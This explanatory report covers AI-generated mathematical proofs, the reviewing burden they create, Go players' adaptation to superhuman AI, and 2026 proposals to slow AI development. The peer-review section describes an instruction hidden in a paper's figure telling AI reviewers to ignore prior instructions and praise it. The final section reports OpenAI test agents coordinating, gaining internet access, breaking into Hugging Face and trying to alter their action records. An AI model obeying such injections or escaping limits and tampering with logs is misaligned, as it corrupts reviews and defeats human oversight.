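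OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. A group of about 10,000 found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into a form that a computer could check. In the proof, a vortex stretches and narrows as it spins ever faster. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost of the computing at $6 million to $10 million.

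Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published results on closely related problems, which he had worked on with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. They had also relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas and had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleges that word of their approach reached OpenAI before the company found its proof. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes him as writing that almost nobody else he knew was trying to use a smooth outside force. He also told NPR that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge.

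OpenAI denies using the pair's work. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication, and that it offered the pair a joint announcement. It says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. The timing supports Buckmaster, since OpenAI admits that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort. But the agents could have found this route without a leak, because two of the four official versions of the prize problem include an outside force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method. Even on OpenAI's account, a rumour that somebody had succeeded was enough to start a multimillion-dollar attempt on the same problem.

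### The Fields medallists and the 722 manuscripts

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint letter. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had become more worried as companies raced to build powerful AI regardless of its value to society. In the letter, which Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the signatories accept that AI could help mathematicians understand more, but object to companies using famous problems to test their models. They argue that mathematicians solve problems to gain insight, and that companies racing for answers leave no time to explain new ideas or credit old ones. About 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter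 by late September.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, covering 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough. The published results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems, and a claimed advance towards the Riemann hypothesis.

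The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. That same day the Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had launched in September, urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

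### What a proof does besides settling a question

Mathematicians value a proof for its ideas as well as for showing that a statement is true. Hardly anyone needs to know that Fermat's Last Theorem holds, but other mathematicians have used the methods Andrew Wiles developed to prove it in the 1990s on many other problems. A famous open problem was a useful target because solving it almost always required a new idea. Other mathematicians could then discuss the idea, simplify it and connect it to what they already knew, and eventually students could learn it from a textbook.

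Working on proofs also trains people. A supervisor often chooses a problem for the skills a student will gain from it, and the answer may matter little to anyone else. If an AI model supplies the answer, the theorem is still proved, but the student learns much less.

Finally, mathematicians earn professional credit for their proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, describes proving theorems as the main measure of achievement for decades. Departments used it in hiring and promotion because someone who had proved hard theorems almost certainly understood the subject. That inference fails if the person could have got the same theorems from a chatbot.

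### What Lean can certify

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write proofs for a computer to check. The author states the theorem precisely and writes out how it follows from definitions and earlier theorems. A small program at the core of Lean checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and return to it later. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for OpenAI's ten August results contained no such gaps. Lean would also catch a wrong sign like the one that invalidated the three October manuscripts, even deep in a long argument.

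But Lean only checks a proof of the statement that the author typed. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so an author who uses them and forgets to exclude zero can "disprove" the theorem in one line, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this because it is a valid disproof of the typed statement. A person must confirm that the typed statement and all its definitions mean what mathematicians intended. This is far quicker than checking every step of a 166-page proof, but in a subject like fluid mechanics it still requires an expert.

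Lean also cannot determine who had an idea first, whether the theorem matters, or which of many thousands of steps contains the insight other mathematicians should learn. The summit at Harvard therefore recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that authors remain responsible for understanding their own papers, even after a computer has checked them.

### What mathematicians had verified by December

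By late September mathematicians generally accepted the Navier-Stokes proof as correct, mainly because the Lean version compiled. This is less than the full acceptance needed for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize. The rules require a published paper, at least two years of scrutiny after publication and general agreement among mathematicians, so nobody could receive the prize before late 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

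The October manuscripts have much weaker support. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions by the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mostly about the majority without a Lean version. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

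### Harms that have happened and harms that people fear

Unchecked claims have already done some damage. The withdrawn manuscripts show how an error can spread when one result depends on another, and readers had less than a day to be misled only because someone found the mistake quickly. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who heads computer science at Oxford, had warned in June that easily produced, inaccurate drafts could fill the literature with false results that others would build on. So far, no mathematician outside OpenAI is known to have published a false theorem because of one of these manuscripts, but any such cases would take time to appear.

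There is also evidence of lost attribution, at least in the August results. This can happen without copying, because a model that has learned from millions of papers may reproduce an argument with no record of its source, and there may be nobody at the company who knows the subject well enough to recognise it. Lost attribution should be easier to correct than most of the harms, because AI can search the literature for earlier versions of an idea. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the October manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better.

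Secrecy about unfinished ideas is harder to measure, and nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians share less than before. They have usually been able to describe a promising approach in a talk because a rival would need months or years to exploit it. If a company can finish the work in four days, saying nothing is safer. The Navier-Stokes dispute also gives them a reason to be careful with chatbots, since the firm that runs the chatbot may be a competitor. Buckmaster says that the leak pushed him and Alpöge to publish early, and he apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop". The summit at Harvard suggested that departments consider letting job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements, which shows that the fear of being scooped has reached hiring.

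AI companies were the first to become secretive. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, told Scientific American that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, an AI system that had solved three difficult competition problems in 2024.

The loss of problems for students is still mostly a fear. A beginner can solve a good thesis problem in a few years with help, which also makes it a likely target for AI. OpenAI says that the average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. But solved problems usually lead to new questions, so the supply may not shrink. If departments give credit for it, students can also learn by proving something that an AI has already proved, much as Go players still study a game in which machines beat them. Doctoral students typically take four to six years to finish, so there will be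 no evidence for some time about the careers of those who began in 2026.

There is better evidence that AI is producing results nobody understands. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR two weeks after the Navier-Stokes announcement that mathematicians had found it very difficult to learn anything from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague could not make sense of the October manuscript on one of his favourite problems. These mathematicians had only had the texts for days or weeks, so their reactions don't show that the proofs will remain obscure.

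Mathematicians have lived with such results before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many colleagues disliked the proof because it gave them little insight. One such theorem was a curiosity, but hundreds could leave mathematicians relying on large parts of their subject that they can't explain or extend.

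### How long 722 manuscripts take to read

For a rough estimate of the work involved, suppose an expert needs 40 hours to check a manuscript that has no Lean version, but only 10 hours if there is one, to confirm that it proves the right statement and to judge the result. Suppose also that 42 percent of the manuscripts have Lean versions, although the published figure counts main results, not manuscripts.

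- 303 manuscripts with Lean versions × 10 hours = 3,030 hours
- 419 manuscripts without them × 40 hours = 16,760 hours
- Total: about 19,800 hours

If a mathematician spends 100 hours a year reviewing other people's work, having one person read each manuscript would take a year of reviewing time from about 200 mathematicians. If none of the manuscripts had Lean versions, the reading would take about 28,900 hours, so Lean saves roughly a third of the time. If the manuscripts that lack Lean versions take 100 hours each, which may be more realistic for badly written ones, the total rises to about 45,000 hours.

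At three hours per manuscript, the model needed about 2,200 hours of reasoning, and many copies can run at once. On these assumptions, people need nine hours to check what the model produces in one hour of reasoning.

The profession as a whole could still absorb one such release. If the 8,000 people who endorsed the Fields medallists' letter split the 19,800 hours evenly, each would spend about two and a half hours checking. But they can't split the work evenly, because often only a handful of people know a subject well enough to check it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean version. If OpenAI published a batch like this every month, checking them would take all the reviewing time of about 2,400 mathematicians, and other companies have similar models.

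AI could do some of the checking as well as the proving. Formalizing more proofs in Lean would reduce the hours people spend checking them, and a model that could rewrite proofs clearly would reduce those hours further. But someone still has to read the result if the aim is for people to understand it.

### Mathematicians who welcome the results

Some mathematicians, though, have welcomed the year's developments. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the October release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier-Stokes problem, was thrilled that somebody had solved it, and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that better mathematical AI could also speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering.

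The best evidence on their side is the work that followed the result of May 2026. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on it, including one in which four mathematicians disproved another well-known conjecture about real numbers. So people did get usable ideas from an AI-generated proof. In that case, though, the company had released a single result, and outside mathematicians had already checked and explained it.

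Others think AI has mostly solved problems that were within reach of existing methods, but for which nobody had had the time or patience to find the right combination. Scientific American's account of the August results supports this view, because the proof about groups combined ideas from two recent papers. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of those papers, called the argument creative but elementary. The Navier-Stokes problem was also closer to being solved than its fame suggests, since mathematicians expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. The model also succeeded on only about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, if each of the 372 groups of results corresponds to one problem.

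If this view is right, proofs may arrive more slowly once AI has found the easy combinations, and mathematicians will still have to supply the new ideas. But the problems AI can solve now include one that had resisted experts for about 90 years, and better models will presumably solve harder ones. Even if the view is right, students have reason to worry, because they usually start with the easier problems.

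The protests have also drawn objections. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, agrees with most of the declaration's values but thinks its recommendations mainly preserve the culture of mathematics. Some customs may be worth changing, such as giving most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. The summit at Harvard similarly asked departments to give more credit for clear explanations, good questions and work on shared libraries of proofs.

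OpenAI says it publishes these results to help scientists and to tell the world how fast AI is improving. It has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. It argues that naming a person as the author of an AI-generated proof would be dishonest. These are reasonable arguments, but the company has commercial reasons too. It plans to sell shares to the public, and Lee suggests that success in mathematics could persuade investors that its models are close to human-level intelligence. This motive doesn't make the proofs less correct, but it helps explain why the company published them before anyone could explain them.

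### Advice, and how far OpenAI followed it

After the letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. They formed an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, admits that companies can ignore the group or use it for publicity. He joined because mathematicians could hardly complain about how AI companies publish results if they refused to explain how to do better. OpenAI made clear from the start that the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

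AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, a week before the October release. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, then explained how they should publish the results if they continued.

| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did in October |
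|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Published results from an unreleased model |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, its reasoning and the cost | Published some summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing, but not the prompts or the model's name |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number it had tried, but not the list of failures that Sutherland wants |
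| Put proofs into Lean where possible | Had done so for about 42 percent of main results by late November |
| Use a scholarly archive that no AI company controls | Used its own collection on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the proofs | Promised workshops and conferences, but gave no dates |

OpenAI could have followed more of this advice by waiting. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought the company should have started with the manuscripts that Lean had verified. On the figures above, that would have cut the first round of checking from 19,800 hours to about 3,000.

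In October 2025 arXiv, where most mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before formal review, tightened its rules for computer science. It now expects review articles and opinion papers in that field to pass peer review elsewhere first, because AI had made them so quick to write. The rule would be hard to extend from surveys, which mostly describe other people's work, to new proofs, because the archive's main purpose is to let researchers share new work before a journal has checked it.

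### The same strain at AI conferences

AI researchers, who publish mainly at conferences, ran short of reviewers earlier than mathematicians did. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received about 3,200 papers in 2017, 9,500 in 2020 and 21,600 in 2025. Submissions tripled before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't explain all of the growth, but they do make it easier to write papers and fake reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined about 76,000 reviews for another large conference, ICLR 2026, and estimated that AI had written 21 percent of them entirely.

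Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers' use of AI. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction told any AI model to ignore its earlier instructions and review the paper favourably. Hidden prompts can also catch reviews written by AI, as they did at a conference mentioned in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

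Organisers have also tested whether AI can improve honest reviewing. At ICLR 2025, researchers randomly chose about 20,000 reviews and had an AI model send the reviewers private suggestions, for instance to make a vague criticism more specific. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions changed their reviews, and independent readers usually preferred the new versions. The 2026 AAAI conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each paper that reached full review. The AI gave no scores, and people still made the decisions.

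Human reviewers set a modest standard for AI to meet. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 882 papers, and they reached different decisions on 23 percent of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

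## Go after machines surpassed the players: skill, careers and purpose

Mathematicians fear that AI will take over the work that gives their profession its purpose. Amodei is more hopeful about purpose in general. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it "does not depend on being the best in the world at something", because people can stay absorbed for a very long time in stories and projects they love. He worries about how society will manage the break between self-worth and economic value.

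Professional players of Go, a board game in which two people place stones to surround territory, have had ten years to find out whether he is right.

### Lee Sedol's defeat and retirement

In March 2016 Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in the world, lost 4–1 in Seoul to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. Most people had expected him to win. He retired in November 2019, and CNN (2019) quotes him explaining that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he could no longer enjoy playing. He also said that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this had vanished since AI appeared. In a later remark, which smatovic (2026) shared in *Article*, a chess forum thread, he said that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an answer key was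 "no longer art".

Lee's case counts against Amodei's claim, since a machine's superiority seems to have ruined the game for him even though he could still beat almost everyone alive. But most other professionals kept playing, and AlphaGo may not have been Lee's only reason to stop. He was 36, old for a champion, and had been in a dispute with the professional players' association since 2016.

### How players learned from the machines

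Before AlphaGo, the best way to improve was to play a professional and then review the game with them. Players now mostly study with KataGo, a free program by the American engineer David Wu, which shows the move most likely to win from any position. At the Korea Baduk Association in Seoul, graphics cards have replaced the shelves of famous old games, according to Dong-Ilbo's *‘알파고 쇼크 이후 10년’…바둑계서 찾은 “AI는 못하고 인간만 할 수 있는 것은?* (2026). A coach of the national team says he mostly studies games between AI programs because they are much better than games between people.

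The best evidence of how this affected human play comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, which covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. An AI program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program preferred. If a player's move left a 52 percent chance when 55 percent was possible, for example, it was three percentage points worse. Shin and colleagues generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns to make these comparisons.

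Shin and colleagues found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI appeared. Players also made more novel moves, meaning moves absent from earlier recorded games, and these became associated with better decisions. The researchers cautiously suggest that AI prompted players to break with tradition and explore, since the timing alone cannot prove the cause.

One weakness of the method is that a player who memorises the opening a program recommends will score well even without understanding it. In the discussion under *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026), an essay on the website LessWrong, one participant argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still repeat what they have memorised. If so, professionals may be no better than before in the middle of the game, where most games are decided. Another possible explanation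 is that AI had the most to teach about the opening.

The essayist Karlsson discusses a theory that Go players learned from Leela Zero, a free program, because it showed the reasoning behind a move, whereas AlphaGo had shown only the move. He is not sure he believes it. If the theory is right, mathematicians who struggle to learn from AI-written proofs might gain more from better explanations than from more proofs.

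Lee, at least, thinks the best players have improved enormously. He compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, to the distance between heaven and earth (Jang, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*).

### Uniform openings and lost habits

Players might get better while their games become more alike. Hong Soon-man, a professor at Yonsei University, measured how many new moves appeared in games from the 1960s to the 2020s. On his scale from 0 to 1, novelty rose from a little over 0.3 in 2015 to nearly 0.6 after AlphaGo. Dong-A Ilbo reports that it fell after KataGo appeared in about 2019 and professionals began to study seriously with AI. The study by Shin and colleagues ends in 2021, so it may cover more of the exploration than of the copying that followed.

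Professionals often play about the first 20 moves from memory, which makes openings look alike. Kim Ji-seok, who has won more than 1,000 games, points out that players always copied the openings of the best. He thinks openings are more varied now because AI suggests many more possibilities than any human master did. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* cites Shin Jin-seo's rate of matching AI's choices, a little over 37 percent, as a sign of how far players imitate machines, but even he picks a different move most of the time. Nobody can follow a program for a whole game, and Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* reports that fights in the centre often break out where a player leaves the memorised sequence.

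The social side of Go has changed more clearly for the worse. Because players can study alone, they meet to study less often, and Segye Ilbo reports that a long-established research group for professionals has lost its base. Pupils once learned manners and attitude from a master as well as technique, sometimes while living in his house. Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about 30 young hopefuls in Seoul, worries that they will lose the ability to think for themselves if AI always supplies the answer. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's interview *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, he says they should understand why a move works before they memorise it. But free software gives a child who lives far from any master better analysis than Lee had at his peak.

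AI has also made it easy to cheat. Vazquez Nunez's LessWrong essay describes students at a Go school who used AI during games. *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes the explanation that most of them cheated out of idle curiosity and laziness rather than for prizes. They would start an honest game, get stuck on an annoying move and glance at the AI program already running on a second screen. Cameras stopped nearly all of the cheating, even though a determined cheat could easily have evaded them. Without any economic pressure, the students were giving up the part of the game that was supposed to be worth doing for its own sake. This counts against Amodei's hope that people will find purpose in projects they love, although the cameras suggest that a mild rule can protect such a project.

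### Money, audiences and new players

The top players can still earn a great deal. Lee won about 1.4 billion won in prize money in 2014, a Korean record at the time, and Shin Jin-seo won slightly more in 2022. Prices rose in between, so top prize winnings stayed roughly steady in real terms. Matches against machines can also bring in money. In July 2026 Shin beat KataGo 2–1 in a televised match with a two-stone head start. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he earned 250 million won, or about $180,000, and that he had said beforehand that nobody could currently beat AI in an even game. In 2023 researchers found a way for a person to beat KataGo in more than 90 percent of games, but it relied on a particular blind spot.

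There are no good figures on whether Go's audience has grown or shrunk. In *8 years later* (2024), written for Google, Lee said that Go became even more popular in Korea after his match. Kim Ji-seok thinks fans care more about watching two people do their best than about seeing the correct move, and that this is why Go's popularity has not collapsed.

The Korean association estimates that the number of people who can play fell by only 4 percent, from about 9.2 million in 2015 to 8.83 million in 2023. But this number would fall slowly even if children lost interest, because adults rarely forget the rules. If people count as players for 60 years after they learn, and their number used to be steady, a 4 percent fall in eight years would mean about 30 percent fewer beginners. South Korean births fell by almost a third between 2000 and 2015, so having fewer children in the country might alone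 account for that. In 2024 Myongji University decided to close its department of Go studies, the first in the world, which also suggests that fewer young people want a career in the game. None of this shows how much of the decline is due to AI.

Chess has a longer record, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* says that today's top grandmasters, who study constantly with chess programs, are stronger than any earlier generation. The Decoder reports that, unlike Lee, Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, another former world champion, find the programs instructive. Human chess has flourished online, but Vazquez Nunez estimates that at most a few hundred people follow the yearly computer championship live. Chess sites detect and punish cheating more actively than Go sites do.

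Chess players also tried working with machines. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess in under four hours, a human partner added nothing, according to Asimov Press. If employers had been paying people for the quality of their chess moves, those people would have lost their jobs then.

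### Why most jobs are unlike professional Go

Spectators pay to see people compete, so a stronger machine does not replace the players, just as motorbikes do not replace marathon runners. But employers and customers pay most workers for their output. Someone who needs an accurate translation of a contract will usually use a machine if it is cheaper and as good. Professional Go is therefore weak evidence about whether translators would keep their income, or would want to go on translating without it.

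Even within Go, the work that resembles an ordinary job, such as teaching, has suffered most. Professionals used to know best which move was right, and students paid them for that knowledge. The program KataGo now provides it for free. A teacher can still offer encouragement, discipline and explanations that a ten-year-old understands, but can no longer claim to judge moves better than the software.

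Some other occupations depend on who does the work. Concertgoers want to see a musician play, and many patients would want to hear bad news from a human being. But the public can watch only so many contests and performances. South Korea has a few hundred professional Go players, and only the best live well on prize money.

### What work provides besides income

In 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the classic study of people who lost their work. They studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed around 1930, leaving most families with nobody in work. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them, and clubs and political groups became less active. The researchers had expected that people with so much free time might at least read more or take part in politics. When they asked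 men to account for their day, many could hardly say what they had done between getting up and going to bed.

Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status, and regular activity. Go players who still train and compete keep all five, whereas the unemployed of Marienthal lost them all at once. Women there coped better with time, though, because they still had households to run.

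But the villagers also became very poor, which could explain much of their apathy. The researchers found that families they called unbroken had an average monthly income of 34 schillings per adult, compared with 19 for those they called apathetic. Marienthal therefore cannot show what would happen to people who lost their jobs in a rich society that replaced their wages.

An experiment that Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues published in 2022 comes closer. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same money without work, or neither. The work improved mental health considerably more than the money alone did, and two-thirds of those who had worked were willing to work for a while without pay. This is strong evidence that work can matter apart from income. But people in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill a day, so the effect might be smaller among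 people with hobbies, clubs and the money to travel.

Part of the harm of unemployment comes from social expectations. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age. They had no job before or after, but retired people aren't expected to work. This supports Amodei's view that people could detach self-worth from economic value, since millions of pensioners already do. It is much less certain that a 30-year-old could do the same. In Marienthal, nearly everyone was out of work, yet people still felt they ought to have a job.

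People may not need much paid work to get these benefits. In a 2019 British study of more than 71,000 people, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that working about eight hours a week was associated with as much benefit to mental health as working full-time. If that relationship is causal, a society with little work left could protect many people's mental health by sharing the work out, provided it also found them another source of income.

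### Ten years for one small profession

Go and chess show that people can care deeply about an activity long after machines excel at it. This refutes the strongest pessimistic view, that human effort becomes pointless once a machine does better. It is weaker evidence that individuals adapt, because journalists writing about life after AlphaGo mostly interview people who stayed. Players who quietly gave up and children who never started are hard to find.

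Some of the adaptation also came from new players replacing old ones. Shin Jin-seo turned 16 the month Lee lost to AlphaGo, so he built nearly all of his adult career around AI. Lee had spent more than two decades learning a different idea of what Go was for. By March 2026 he sounded more hopeful, and The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* quotes him as saying that "the human game can continue". He was speaking at a promotional event for an AI company, but his new life seems to suit him. He teaches at a university, and *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026) reports that he told business leaders in a speech that conviction, philosophy and narrative belong only to humans. He took years to adapt, and he had fame and savings that few people who lose a job have.

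Go players had much longer to adjust than the one to five years that Amodei gives entry-level office workers, and they kept the same rules, rivals and tournaments. Kim Jeong-hyeon, a ten-year-old in Ryu's generation of pupils, won the junior division of a world youth championship in 2025 and uses AI only to prepare openings. He has no memory of a time when people were better at Go than machines, so he did not have to adjust as older players did. An accountant who loses her job at 45 would have to give up an idea of useful work that she has held all her life.

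## The 2026 proposals to slow AI, and whether slower progress is safer

Slowing AI down would give office workers and everyone else more time to adjust. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". In September, he published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

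Amodei's objection in January was about competition. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, he said, authoritarian governments would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, in which democracies kept advanced chips from their rivals and used the resulting lead to work more carefully. He wanted limited rules at first, and stronger action only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

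In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for wanting more done to slow AI. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in July involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not explain how he arrived at those figures.

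Both reasons concern how dangerous AI is, whereas his January objection was that nobody could enforce a slowdown. An accident at OpenAI does not make it easier to restrain a rival government. He partly avoids this problem by asking for less than a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks researchers can use the time better now than in 2023, when others first called for a pause, because models then were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave.

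His position has moved less than the two titles suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His claim about acceleration is open to question. In the same month as his first essay, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to AI research was not yet large enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

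### Three steps and the replies to them

Amodei's essay takes up a phrase already in use and links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of AI companies published in July. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested in 2025 that AI researchers might act together in this way, by refusing to work for companies that crossed certain lines. They thought researchers should do so soon, because they would lose most of their influence once AI could do their jobs.

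His plan has three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some such agreements would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it. The evaluators matter for all three steps, because no company will slow down if it can't check whether its rivals are keeping their promises.

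Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities is very different from slowing research, because a company could keep using its secret model to build a better one, and AI research would be as fast as ever. But people outside the company would have longer to prepare, and harms like dependence on chatbots would spread more slowly, because they require a product people can use.

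Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. That accusation has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants any slowdown to come with tighter limits on China's access to chips.

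In late September, the American government set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with several technology companies. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his proposal for evaluators, but it is voluntary. The government accepted some of the proposed checks but no limit on the speed of AI development.

### What had changed by December

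By the end of November Anthropic had slowed some of its own work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and will move more than 100 others. It is also testing a rule that researchers may not use a new frontier model to make its successors more capable for the first 14 days after training, though safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost of the news, adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

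Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Google had released four since the middle of October. One company has delayed one training run, and there is no sign yet that the industry as a whole has slowed.

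The evaluators have started work, but Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised. He thinks the companies mean well but find it expensive and awkward to let outsiders in while protecting their trade secrets.

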